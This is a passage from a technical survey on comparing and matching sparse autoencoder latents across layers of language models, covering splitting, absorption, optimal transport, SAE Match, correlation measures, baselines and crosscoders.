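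$$s_{\text{caus}}^{\text{lin}}(i,j) = \rho_{\text{act}}(i,j)\,\times\,\cos(J_A d_i,\, J_B d_j),$$

with $J_A = J_B K$, where *K* describes how a small change at layer A alters the stream at layer B.

Suppose the sublayers between A and B cancel the first coordinate and write the same amount along the second, so *K* sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). For simplicity, let $J_B$ leave vectors unchanged. A latent at A that writes (1, 0) then has a decoder cosine of 1 but a transformed cosine of 0 with a latent at B that also writes (1, 0). The two values swap if the latent at B writes (0, 1) instead.

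This last pair could be one feature that has moved to a new direction, or two features, with the earlier one causing the later. For example, an upstream latent for the Eiffel Tower might activate a downstream latent for Paris, and both would then make the word "Paris" more likely. At a single site, similar effects suggest that two latents describe the same part of the vector. Between layers, the earlier latent may simply act through the later one, and causal similarity can't distinguish this from a single feature that persists.

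In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how often causally linked latents have low decoder cosine similarity. They looked for triples of latents in Pythia-160M, with one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the output of the layer 8 MLP, and one in the residual stream after layer 8. In 38,125 triples, ablating the MLP latent changed the last latent by at least two standard deviations. In 88 percent of these, the MLP latent's decoder cosine with both of the other latents was below 0.7. The figure was 54 percent in Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the highest-ranked candidates.

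These numbers show that a low decoder cosine doesn't rule out a causal link. They don't show that cosine misses 88 percent of persisting features, because they concern causes, and a cause need not resemble its effect. A high cosine doesn't guarantee a causal link. Ablation had a strong effect in only 70 percent of the triples where the MLP latent and the later latent had a cosine of at least 0.7.

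### Splitting

As the apostrophe latents suggested, one dictionary may divide a feature that another keeps whole. Researchers call this feature splitting. Suppose that a parent latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens. In another dictionary, one child latent fires with the same strength on 64 of those tokens and a second child fires on the other 36. All three write in the same direction. The co-activations with the parent are

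$$\frac{64}{\sqrt{100 \times 64}} = 0.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{36}{\sqrt{100 \times 36}} = 0.6 .$$

A one-to-one matching would pair the parent with the first child and leave the second without its true counterpart, even though both children have a decoder cosine of 1 with the parent. The children's co-activation with each other is 0, but their activations sum exactly to the parent's, so the parent corresponds to the two children as a group.

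Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a split of this kind within a single dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 7112 responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 to tokens that start with an uppercase "L". To test for splitting, they train a simple classifier on one latent, then on two, and check whether its accuracy jumps. It did for the letter L, because neither latent alone covers both cases. They don't consider such a split a serious obstacle, since both parts remain easy to identify.

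### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. It arises when a specific feature never occurs without a general one, as the word "short" never occurs without "starts with S". A dictionary can use one fewer active latent on "short" by including the "starts with S" direction in the latent for that word and switching off the general latent. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the general feature stopped firing wherever the specific feature was present.

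Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6,510 looks like a good detector of words that start with "S", but it doesn't fire on "short", where latent 1,085 fires instead. Latent 1,085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a trained classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6,510's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction before ablating it, the effect was no longer significant.

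The table compares two idealized dictionaries, one that represents the two features separately and one with absorption. In dictionary A, the general latent fires on 100 tokens and the specific latent fires on 10 of them, both with strength 1 and in orthogonal directions. In dictionary B, the general latent fires only on the other 90 tokens, and a combined latent fires on the 10. The last column assumes that *J* preserves angles.

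| Pair (A, B) | Decoder similarity | Co-activation | Linearized causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| general, general | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| general, combined | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| specific, combined | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| specific, general | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two general latents look almost identical by every measure, although one misses a whole class of tokens. The specific and combined latents fire on exactly the same tokens, but ablating the combined latent also removes the general feature. High similarity in either pair could mislead someone who used a latent from the pair to monitor or remove a feature.

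### Features with more than one dimension

Suvorikova and colleagues also note that some features have a multidimensional structure. Suppose a feature is a position on a circle, which takes a plane to describe instead of a single direction. One dictionary could cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent any point in the plane with nonnegative activations. But the highest cosine between latents from different dictionaries is cos 60° = 0.5, and every latent has two equally good partners. Pairwise matching would give a low similarity even though both dictionaries contain the whole feature. It is more appropriate to compare the planes, but a researcher first has to work out which latents belong together.

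### Transport plans as a many-to-many comparison

Suvorikova and colleagues replace one-to-one pairs with an optimal transport plan, which divides each latent's weight among counterparts in the other dictionary. A latent's weight is its activation energy, $E[z_i^2]$, divided by the total energy of its dictionary. The weights are $a_i$ in dictionary A and $b_j$ in dictionary B. A plan is a table of nonnegative numbers $P_{ij}$ whose row sums equal $a_i$ and whose column sums equal $b_j$. These required sums, called the marginals, ensure that the plan uses all of each latent's weight exactly once.

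Moving weight between dissimilar latents costs more. With co-activation as the measure, the cost of a pair is

$$c_{ij} = 2\,(1 - \rho_{\text{act}}(i,j)),$$

and the best plan makes the total of $c_{ij}P_{ij}$ as small as possible. Suvorikova and colleagues add a penalty of strength ε that favors spreading the weight out, which makes the solution unique and quick to compute. The transported fraction $P_{ij}/a_i$ is then the share of latent *i*'s weight that the plan assigns to latent *j*.

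In the splitting example, the plan sends 64 percent of the parent's weight to one child and 36 percent to the other, and all of each child's weight comes from the parent. The total cost is 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.54, so even a perfect split doesn't count as perfect agreement. In the absorption example, with no spreading penalty, 90 percent of the general latent's weight goes to its counterpart and 10 percent to the combined latent. That 10 percent equals the share of the general latent's energy that the combined latent has absorbed. The two shares match when the plan contains only these latents, since in a full dictionary they would compete with all the others for weight.

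The weight matched between two latents can make up much more of one than of the other. In one pair of TinyStories-1M dictionaries, two latents both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On documents about families, the plan assigned 98.75 percent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76 percent of the second's weight. It is therefore more accurate to say that the first corresponds to about half of the second than to call them the same feature.

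Several choices affect these fractions. The plan must assign all the weight, so even a latent with no good counterpart receives partners. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore also report how much of a latent's weight goes to partners whose mismatch is below a chosen threshold. The spreading penalty can move weight away from even an exact match. When they compared Pythia-160M dictionaries with themselves at ε = 0.10, only 28 to 29 percent of the weight stayed on the same latent. Energy weighting gives more influence to latents that fire often or strongly. In dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents for GPT-2 small, 6 to 11 latents carried about half of the energy, and these latents often fired on punctuation and function words.

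The transported fraction also depends on the choice of text. With the TinyStories-1M dictionaries fixed, switching between stories about animals and stories about families changed it significantly in 91 of 120 tests. Replacing co-activation costs with causal costs can also change the transport plan. Suvorikova and colleagues construct an absorption case in which the minimum-cost plan moves as much of the specific latent's weight as possible to the remaining general latent, although the two latents never fire together.

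On the three-latent circle, a transport plan with decoder costs and equal weights would split each latent equally between its two neighbors. This is better than an arbitrary one-to-one pairing, but the cost would still not show that the two planes are identical. Although a transport plan can match many latents to many others, it does not test whether one group of latents jointly represents the same thing as another.

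One could apply the calculation to two layers by using co-activation costs, which don't require a shared decoder space. How well the fractions would track persistence in that case is unknown.

### Whether causal role should decide

One conclusion from these disagreements is that two latents can be the same feature only relative to a criterion. On this view, the claim "latent *i* and latent *j* are the same feature" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the text, and the threshold. Suvorikova and colleagues come close to this position when they say that transported fractions measure correspondence under a chosen cost and don't by themselves establish shared meaning or equal effects on the output.

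The rival view gives priority to what a latent does in the model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it activates when the concept appears in the input and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. The definition concerns a single part, but it extends naturally to two latents, which would be the same feature if each met both conditions for the same concept.

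Absorption is the strongest support for this view. The main "starts with S" latent does not activate on the word "short", so the feature seems absent if we look only at activations. Only the ablation revealed that another latent was supplying it. If the aim is to explain what the model computes, a similarity between latents matters little when it has no bearing on the output.

But an experimenter who compares latents by causal role still has to choose which output to measure, which inputs to average over, and how large a change to make. Ronge and colleagues found that the effects of steering Llama 3.1 were sensitive to the layer, the strength, and the context, so two latents could have the same role under one setting and different roles under another. The causal measure also gives the two halves of a split feature a similarity of 0, and it can give a cause and its effect in different layers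 a similarity of 1.

The relative view is therefore right about measurement, but some criteria suit a given claim better than others. Co-activation is suitable evidence that two latents detect the same thing, but showing that they have the same effect requires an intervention. Showing that a feature persists across layers requires both kinds of evidence, plus some way to rule out that one latent merely causes the other. Decoder cosine similarity alone is not enough to establish any of these claims.

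Matching latents by a similarity threshold can also fail over many layers, because similarity doesn't carry over from one match to the next the way identity does. If A is the same feature as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. But three directions in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees have a cosine of 0.77 between neighbors, which passes a threshold of 0.7, while the cosine between the first and the last is only 0.17. A chain of good matches can therefore end at a latent that has little in common with the first, which a researcher can detect by comparing the two directly.

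## Matching latents between layers

Researchers can match latents in a trained dictionary for layer A to latents in another for a later layer B by comparing their weights, which requires no text. They can also run the model on a large body of text and compare where the latents fire. Both methods find a best match for almost every latent, so researchers also need a way to reject poor matches.

### The assignment problem in SAE Match

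SAE Match, the method of Balagansky and colleagues, compares weights. It searches for the reordering μ that pairs latent *i* at layer A with latent μ(*i*) at layer B at the smallest total squared distance between decoder directions:

$$\min_{\mu} \sum_{i} \lVert d_i^{A} - d_{\mu(i)}^{B} \rVert^2 .$$

Each latent at B can have only one partner at A, so finding the best pairing μ is a linear assignment problem, like giving each of *M* workers one of *M* jobs at the lowest total cost. Standard algorithms solve it. The lengths of the directions contribute the same amount under every pairing, so the best μ also has the largest total dot product, $\sum_i d_i^{A} \cdot d_{\mu(i)}^{B}$.

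In their experiments, Balagansky and colleagues added the squared distances between encoder weights to those between decoder weights. On layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2, matching with the decoder weights alone worked about as well as using both, while matching with the encoder weights alone worked poorly.

### Folding thresholds into the weights

Decoder directions of length 1 contain no information about how strongly a latent usually writes. In a JumpReLU SAE, some of that information is in the threshold θ. The residual stream of Gemma 2 gets larger with depth, and Balagansky and colleagues found that the average threshold grows along with it. They therefore move the threshold into the weights before matching, a step they call parameter folding:

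$$e_i' = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1 .$$

The activation shrinks by a factor of $\theta_i$ and the decoder direction grows by the same factor, so the SAE's output doesn't change.

For example, suppose a latent at layer A has θ = 2, *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and a pre-activation of 6. Before folding, it contributes 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8). After folding, its activation is 3 and its decoder vector is (1.2, 1.6), which gives the same contribution. Suppose a latent at layer B has the same *d* but θ = 3, so its folded decoder vector is (1.8, 2.4). The squared distance between the two decoder vectors is 0 before folding and 1 after. A folded activation of 3 at layer B contributes (5.4, 7.2), which is 1.5 times as much as at layer A because the threshold is 1.5 times as large.

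Folding also changes which pairs the method selects. The squared lengths of the folded vectors still add up to the same total under every pairing, so for decoder weights the method now maximizes

$$\sum_i \theta_i^{A}\, \theta_{\mu(i)}^{B} \cos\!\left(d_i^{A}, d_{\mu(i)}^{B}\right) .$$

Take two latents at layer A with thresholds 1 and 3, and two at layer B with thresholds 1.2 and 3.6.

| Pair | Cosine | Product of thresholds | Folded score |
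|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| A2 and B2 | 0.85 | 10.8 | 9.18 |
| A1 and B2 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 3.24 |
| A2 and B1 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 3.24 |

Without folding, the method pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.80, compared with 1.65 for the other pairing. With folding, it pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total of 10.14 compared with 6.48. Folding favors matching latents of similar scale, even though their cosines are slightly lower here.

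Balagansky and colleagues attribute the benefit of folding to the growth of the residual stream from layer to layer, but this growth alone couldn't change a pairing based on decoder weights. If all latents within a layer had the same threshold, folding would multiply every score by the same number and leave the best pairing unchanged. Any change has to come from differences in threshold within a layer or, in the full method, from how folding changes the balance between encoder and decoder weights.

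### What the Gemma 2 experiments found

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on the residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B. Matching with folded weights gave a lower error on the folded scale than matching without folding, but the folded method minimizes that same error.

The judgments of latent descriptions are more informative. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini rated each matched pair as the same, possibly the same, or different. Each experiment used about 1,600 judgments, covering 100 paths across 16 layers. Folding produced more favorable ratings and raised what Balagansky and colleagues call the matching score, the probability that paired latents are active together.

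In the early layers, the judge rated almost no pairs as the same, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven sparsity. Their dictionaries for layers 0 to 5 averaged 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68 active latents per token. With 141 active latents at layer 2 and 59 at layer 3, a one-to-one matching leaves at least 82 of the 141 with an inactive partner. With more evenly sparse dictionaries, the matched latents approximated the next layer's activations better.

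Uneven sparsity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the dictionaries for layers 5 to 9 were similarly sparse, averaging 68 to 73 active latents, yet almost no pairs there were rated "same". Poor descriptions may also have lowered the ratings. The matching score fell in the early layers too, but not to zero, so some of the pairs the judge rejected did fire together. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe.

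They also tested whether matched latents could stand in for the next layer. They encoded the stream after layer *t*, gave each activation to the latent's partner, and decoded with the dictionary of layer *t* + 1, skipping that layer's own computation:

$$\hat{x}^{\,t+1} = c^{\,t+1} + \sum_i z_i^{\,t}\, d_{\mu(i)}^{\,t+1} .$$

From about layer 10 onward, this raised the model's loss only slightly. But passing layer *t*'s own reconstruction forward without matching worked about as well in the later layers. In a closer test on layers 20 and 21, the unmatched reconstruction raised the loss less than the matched latents did. The small rise in loss therefore reflects the similarity of neighboring layers more than the quality of the matching.

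### Latents with no counterpart

A one-to-one matching can break up good pairs because it has to pair every latent. Suppose A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.5 with B2, while A2 has a cosine of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.3, so the method breaks up the best pair, A1 and B1, to avoid pairing A2 with B2.

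It is better to let the assignment leave latents unmatched than to discard weak pairs afterwards. If staying unmatched counts as a cosine of 0.7, the best solution pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 unmatched, for a total of 1.6. Discarding weak pairs afterwards would remove the pair of A1 and B2 but wouldn't restore the pair of A1 and B1.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) drop the one-to-one constraint. They match each latent to the one in the other layer with the highest decoder cosine similarity. Several latents can therefore share a match, which suits split features. A low similarity to the best match indicates that a latent has no obvious counterpart, though they had to set a separate cutoff for each layer. They build their flow graphs from these matches.

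The choice between the two rules may not matter much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the two rules gave nearly identical sets of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978, for dictionaries trained from different random seeds. However, those dictionaries were trained on the same layer, and dictionaries from different layers may have more latents with no counterpart.

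### Correlation and co-occurrence

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and compared the activations of each of the 24,576 latents at one layer with those of every latent at the next. This gave about 6 billion pairs across the model.

One of their measures was the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between activations. For the other three, they counted a latent as active when it reached at least 20 percent of its maximum activation. Let $N_u$ and $N_d$ be the numbers of tokens on which the upstream and downstream latents are active, and $N_{ud}$ the number on which both are. Then

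$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{N_{ud}}{N_u}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{N_{ud}}{N_d}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{N_{ud}}{N_u + N_d - N_{ud}} .$$

The table shows how these measures separate different relationships.

| Relationship | $N_u$ | $N_d$ | $N_{ud}$ | Sufficiency | Necessity | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass-through | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| specializing | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
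| one input of an OR | 40 | 100 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Balcells and colleagues count a latent as passing to the next layer if its correlation with some latent there is at least 0.95. In GPT-2 small, one chain of latents for panic and fear ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with a correlation of at least 0.97 at every link. By the same criterion, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80 percent did so in later layers. Latents in this model therefore persisted more in the early layers, whereas SAE Match found more persistence in the late layers of Gemma 2. The two studies used different models, dictionaries and measures, so neither pattern is safe to generalize.

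In one example of specialization, a latent at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent at layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court.

Balcells and colleagues also looked for latents that resemble logic gates. A layer-2 latent for Estonia had a necessity of at least 0.999 with each of two layer-1 latents, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. They treat this as an approximate AND, but it shows only that both upstream latents are active whenever the Estonia latent is. In a true AND, the Estonia latent would also fire whenever both upstream latents do. They identify approximate ORs by high sufficiency, which shows that either input is enough to activate the downstream latent but not whether that latent also fires when both inputs are inactive.

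Latents fire so rarely that chance co-firings can also distort their correlations. With 2 million tokens, 96 percent of latent pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together no more than ten times, and with 10 million tokens 86 percent still did. Balcells and colleagues found that the average correlation changed by only 0.00019 when they used 100 million tokens. But nearly all of those correlations are close to zero, so a stable average is little evidence that the few high ones, which matter for matching, are also stable.

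Correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations. Rank correlation is also unchanged by any rescaling that preserves their order. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) uses rank correlation to find the best match for a latent across both layers and training checkpoints.

Balcells and colleagues also tried decoder cosine but dropped it early after unpromising results. Laptev and colleagues found cosine useful, at least between neighboring sites in Gemma 2.

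### Comparing the contexts in which latents fire

Two latents can respond to the same kind of text without firing on exactly the same tokens, in which case the correlation between their activations understates their similarity. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead compares the model's activation vectors at the tokens where each latent fires most strongly.

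Their method takes the 500 tokens that activate each latent most strongly and weights them in proportion to the latent's activation. It represents the tokens of both latents by the model's vectors at the same layer, which puts the two in a common space. The distance between the latents is the smallest total of weight times distance needed to move one set of weights onto the other. For example, if one latent has all its weight on a single token, and the other splits its weight equally between that token and a second one at distance 4, then half of the weight has to move a distance of 4, so the latents are 2 apart. The transport plans of Suvorikova and colleagues move weight between latents instead of tokens.

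Cao and colleagues compared the method with decoder cosine and a version of SAE Match. The table shows the percentage of matches that a language model judged similar from descriptions of the two latents. "Composed" means they matched latents layer by layer and joined the results.

| Model and layers | Transport | Cosine | SAE Match | Cosine, composed | SAE Match, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
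| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68 | 66 | 56 | | |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23 | 20 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 59 | 20 | 17 | | |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 34 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 35 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

Transport's large advantage over cosine on Gemma comes from dictionaries for MLP outputs. No skip connection links one MLP's output directly to the next, so there is less reason to expect their decoder directions to agree. On GPT-2, where the dictionaries describe the residual stream, the gap is small. Each percentage is based on 100 latents and has a sampling error of up to about 5 points, so the results for layers 5 and 6 don't show which method is better.

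The test also somewhat favors transport, because both transport and the descriptions draw on the tokens that activate the latents. The version of SAE Match that Cao and colleagues used also differs from Balagansky and colleagues' design. It uses only decoder directions, scaled by each latent's smallest positive activation instead of its threshold.

### Errors over several layers

To match layer A to a more distant layer C, one can match A to B and B to C and then join the two steps:

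$$\mu_{A \to C}(i) \approx \mu_{B \to C}\big(\mu_{A \to B}(i)\big) .$$

Balagansky and colleagues compared composed matches with direct matches between distant layers, starting from layers 10, 12 and 20. The similarity of the descriptions declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. The composed matches were adequate for nearby layers but worse than the direct ones for more distant layers.

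Composed matches become less reliable as the chain gets longer because every link has to be right. Cao and colleagues found that cosine matching from layer 5 to layer 6 of GPT-2 succeeded 66 percent of the time. If all six links from layer 5 to layer 11 were equally reliable and failed independently, the whole chain would succeed about 8 percent of the time, which is also the rate they measured. The same calculation for SAE Match gives 3 percent, while the measured rate was 7 percent. Some of the measured successes could be unrelated latents that were wrongly judged similar.

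Like decoder cosines, correlations can be high between neighboring latents in a chain but lower between its two ends. This is because a correlation is also the cosine of an angle, in this case between two latents' lists of activations after subtracting each list's average. In the panic chain, the correlations between adjacent layers from layer 0 to layer 5 are 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. The corresponding angles add up to about 50 degrees, so the correlation between the two ends is at least about 0.64 and may be much higher.

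Laptev and colleagues prefer links between nearby layers, because a feature's meaning can change too much for direct matching between distant ones. Composing these links can suit a study of gradual change, but a direct comparison is better evidence that the same feature is present at both ends.

### Thresholds and null baselines

Balcells and colleagues set their correlation threshold of 0.95 by inspecting pairs of latents alongside GPT-3.5's descriptions, judging whether each pair meant the same thing, and adjusting the threshold accordingly. This is a sensible way to choose a working value, but it depends on descriptions they knew to be unreliable. An error threshold for SAE Match is no easier to set, because the scale of the weights differs between layer pairs.

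A threshold also needs a null baseline, the score that the same procedure would give to unrelated latents. Matching selects the best of thousands of candidates, so the score of an average random pair is too low a baseline. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero, but the highest cosine among 16,384 random candidates averages about 0.08. Real decoder directions aren't spread evenly over the space, so their chance level may be higher. For activations, a researcher can estimate the baseline by pairing each document at layer A with a different document at layer B and repeating the entire search for best partners.

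Shared starting weights can raise the baseline much further. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes an SAE for Pythia-160M whose trained decoder had an average matched cosine of 0.895 with its own random starting weights, partly because the decoder directions moved little during training. If two layers' dictionaries started from the same random weights, they could have similar directions without sharing a feature. Matching each trained dictionary to the other's starting weights would reveal this.

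Another control shuffles the matched partners among the latents. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) used it in vision models, giving each latent a match that belonged to another. The same control would show how often a language-model judge calls unrelated descriptions similar, a figure missing from Cao and colleagues' comparison. Because the original partners were chosen using the matching score, a fair comparison with shuffled partners requires a different measure, such as agreement on new text.

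### What a match leaves open about causation

Even a match that beats every baseline doesn't show that the earlier latent caused the later one. Both may respond to the same words through separate mechanisms, or a sublayer in between may write the feature again from other information.

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells and colleagues ablated upstream latents and measured the average change in their downstream partners to test whether similar latents are causally connected. They sampled 110 pairs from each range of similarity, ten for each pair of neighboring layers. More similar pairs tended to show larger effects under all four similarity measures, though this relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity, and some similar pairs showed little causal connection.

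A small effect from removing an upstream latent doesn't prove that a downstream latent is independent of it. If two upstream latents can each activate the same downstream latent on their own, removing one leaves the other still able to activate it. Balcells and colleagues also averaged the changes before taking the absolute value, so increases on some tokens could cancel decreases on others.

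## Dictionaries trained to link or share latents across layers

Matching can only pair the latents that separately trained dictionaries happen to contain. Another approach is to build the correspondence into training, either by giving several layers the same latents or by training one layer's latents to predict those of the next. Designs that share latents differ in which parts of a latent they share:

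| Design | Encoder direction | Activation for a token | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate SAEs | one per layer | one per layer | one per layer |
| multi-layer SAE | shared | one per layer | shared |
| crosscoder | one per layer | shared | one per layer |
| shared encoder | shared | one per layer | one per layer |
| routed dictionary | shared | at one chosen layer only | shared |

In every row but the first, index *i* means something across layers, but only in the parts that the layers share.

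### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single TopK autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer. They treated the vectors from different layers as separate training examples, so the same weights had to serve them all:

$$z_i^{\ell} = \sigma(e_i \cdot x^{\ell} + b_i), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = c + \sum_i z_i^{\ell}\, d_i .$$

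Latent *i* reads and writes the same directions at every layer, so the layer superscript appears on its activation and not on the directions. A researcher can follow that activation for one token from layer to layer.

Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. For individual prompts, they instead found that most latent activations occurred at a single layer, and that a latent's layer could differ from one token to the next. To quantify this, they turned the activations of latent *i* for token *t* into a distribution over layers:

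$$P(\ell \mid t, i) = \frac{z_i^{\ell}(t)}{\sum_m z_i^{m}(t)} .$$

The variance of this distribution is 0 if the latent is active at only one layer. Suppose a latent fires only at layer 5 for one token and only at layer 15 for another, with the same strength. The variance for each token is 0, but the variance for the two together is 25. Across eight language models, the variance for a single token was on the order of 1 to 10 percent of the latent's variance over all tokens. The latent's variance over all tokens was 54 to 88 percent of the variance over all latents, so across many tokens, a typical latent was active over much of the model's depth.

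Low ratios also fit latents that are active over a short run of adjacent layers, as well as those active at a single layer. In a 24-layer model, activations spread evenly over all layers have a variance of about 48. If a latent's own variance is 70 percent of that, or 34, then 1 percent of it is 0.34 and 10 percent is 3.4. Equal activity at *n* adjacent layers has a variance of (*n*² − 1)/12, which is 0.25 for two layers, below the 1 percent mark, and 2.9 for six, below the 10 percent mark. The more direct evidence for single-layer activity is a set of heatmaps for one example prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave".

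The activity may be short because features change direction between layers, so that a different latent takes over. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a set of fitted transformations that bring each layer's vectors closer to the coordinates of the last layer. With the tuned lens, the variance for single tokens made up a larger share of the latent's total, but the overall pattern stayed the same. TopK could also contribute, since a latent switches off when 32 others exceed it, even if its direction is still present. A shared index in this design guarantees a shared direction across layers, but a feature that persists can still move from one index to another.

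### Crosscoders

A crosscoder reads all the layers it covers at once (or several models, when the aim is to compare them). Each latent has an encoder direction for every layer and adds up what they detect:

$$z_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell} e_i^{\ell} \cdot x^{\ell} + b_i\Big) .$$

This one activation then multiplies a separate decoder direction $d_i^{\ell}$ at each layer.

Researchers call this form acausal, because a latent's activation can depend on layers later than the ones it helps to reconstruct. Suppose a model recognizes sarcasm only at layer 12. A crosscoder latent can detect sarcasm there and still have a sizable decoder direction at layer 8. To see why, take a single latent with fixed activations, and measure $x^{\ell}$ from its average. The decoder direction with the smallest squared error is

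$$d^{\ell} = \frac{E[z\, x^{\ell}]}{E[z^2]} .$$

If *z* is always 0 or 1, this is the average of $x^{\ell}$ over the tokens where the latent is active. Certain words may be more common in sarcastic sentences, and the layer-8 direction would then represent those words. The shared index guarantees only that one activation helps reconstruct every layer.

A single activation also makes interventions awkward. To ablate the latent at layer 8, an experimenter first has to run the model through all its layers to compute $z_i$. Encoding the ablated run then gives one new value, which mixes the ablation itself with the response of later layers. Lawson and colleagues began with a joint encoding of this kind but abandoned it, partly because it has no separate activation for each layer to plot.

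A causal crosscoder limits each latent to reading one layer *s* and writing to that layer and later ones:

$$z_i^{s} = \sigma(e_i^{s} \cdot x^{s} + b_i^{s}), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = c^{\ell} + \sum_{s \le \ell} \sum_i z_i^{s}\, d_i^{\,s \to \ell} .$$

Cross-layer transcoders use the same arrangement to reconstruct MLP outputs. Each latent index belongs to the layer the latent reads from, and the latent's decoder directions for later layers describe what tends to follow when it is active. But "causal" refers only to the order of the layers. Training fits the later directions to correlations, so they can include features that occur alongside the latent without depending on it.

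### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Researchers have often used the lengths of a latent's decoder directions, known as decoder norms, to judge which layers it spans. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, show that this can be misleading. They compare two measures, both of which run from 1 to the number of layers. Norm coherence uses the decoder norms:

$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert}{\max_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert} .$$

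Functional coherence measures which layers the activation depends on. Let $z_i^{(-\ell)}$ be the latent's activation after setting $x^{\ell}$ to zero at the crosscoder's input and leaving the other layers alone. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$S_i^{\ell} = E\left|\frac{z_i - z_i^{(-\ell)}}{z_i}\right|, \qquad c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}} .$$

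A latent that covers three layers with decoder norms of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 has a norm coherence of 2.7. If removing the layers one at a time changes its activation by 5, 90 and 5 percent, its functional coherence is only 1.00/0.90 ≈ 1.1, because it writes to all three layers but reads almost entirely from the middle one.

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of 8, while functional coherence averaged about 2, which they interpret as dependence on about two layers. A value of 2 could also come from one dominant layer and seven others that each matter a seventh as much. In either case, the decoder norms greatly overestimate how many layers matter.

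High functional coherence doesn't show that a feature persists. Suppose a latent reads +*u* at layer 9 and −*u* at layer 8, and the strength of *u* grows from 1 to 3 between them. The latent's activation is 2. Removing the layer 8 input raises it by 50 percent, to 3, and removing the layer 9 input lowers it by 100 percent, to 0. The latent's functional coherence is 1.5 out of 2, even though it activates only when *u* gets stronger between the layers.

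### Factorization and layer masking

Demou and colleagues say crosscoder latents depend on so few layers because nothing ties a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at another, and because the loss doesn't penalize a latent for relying on a single layer. Their factorized masked crosscoders (fmxcoders) change both.

Factorization builds all the encoder directions from a common stock of parts, and does the same for the decoder directions. In the simpler of their two versions,

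$$e_i^{\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} U_{ir}\, V_{\ell r}\, w_r .$$

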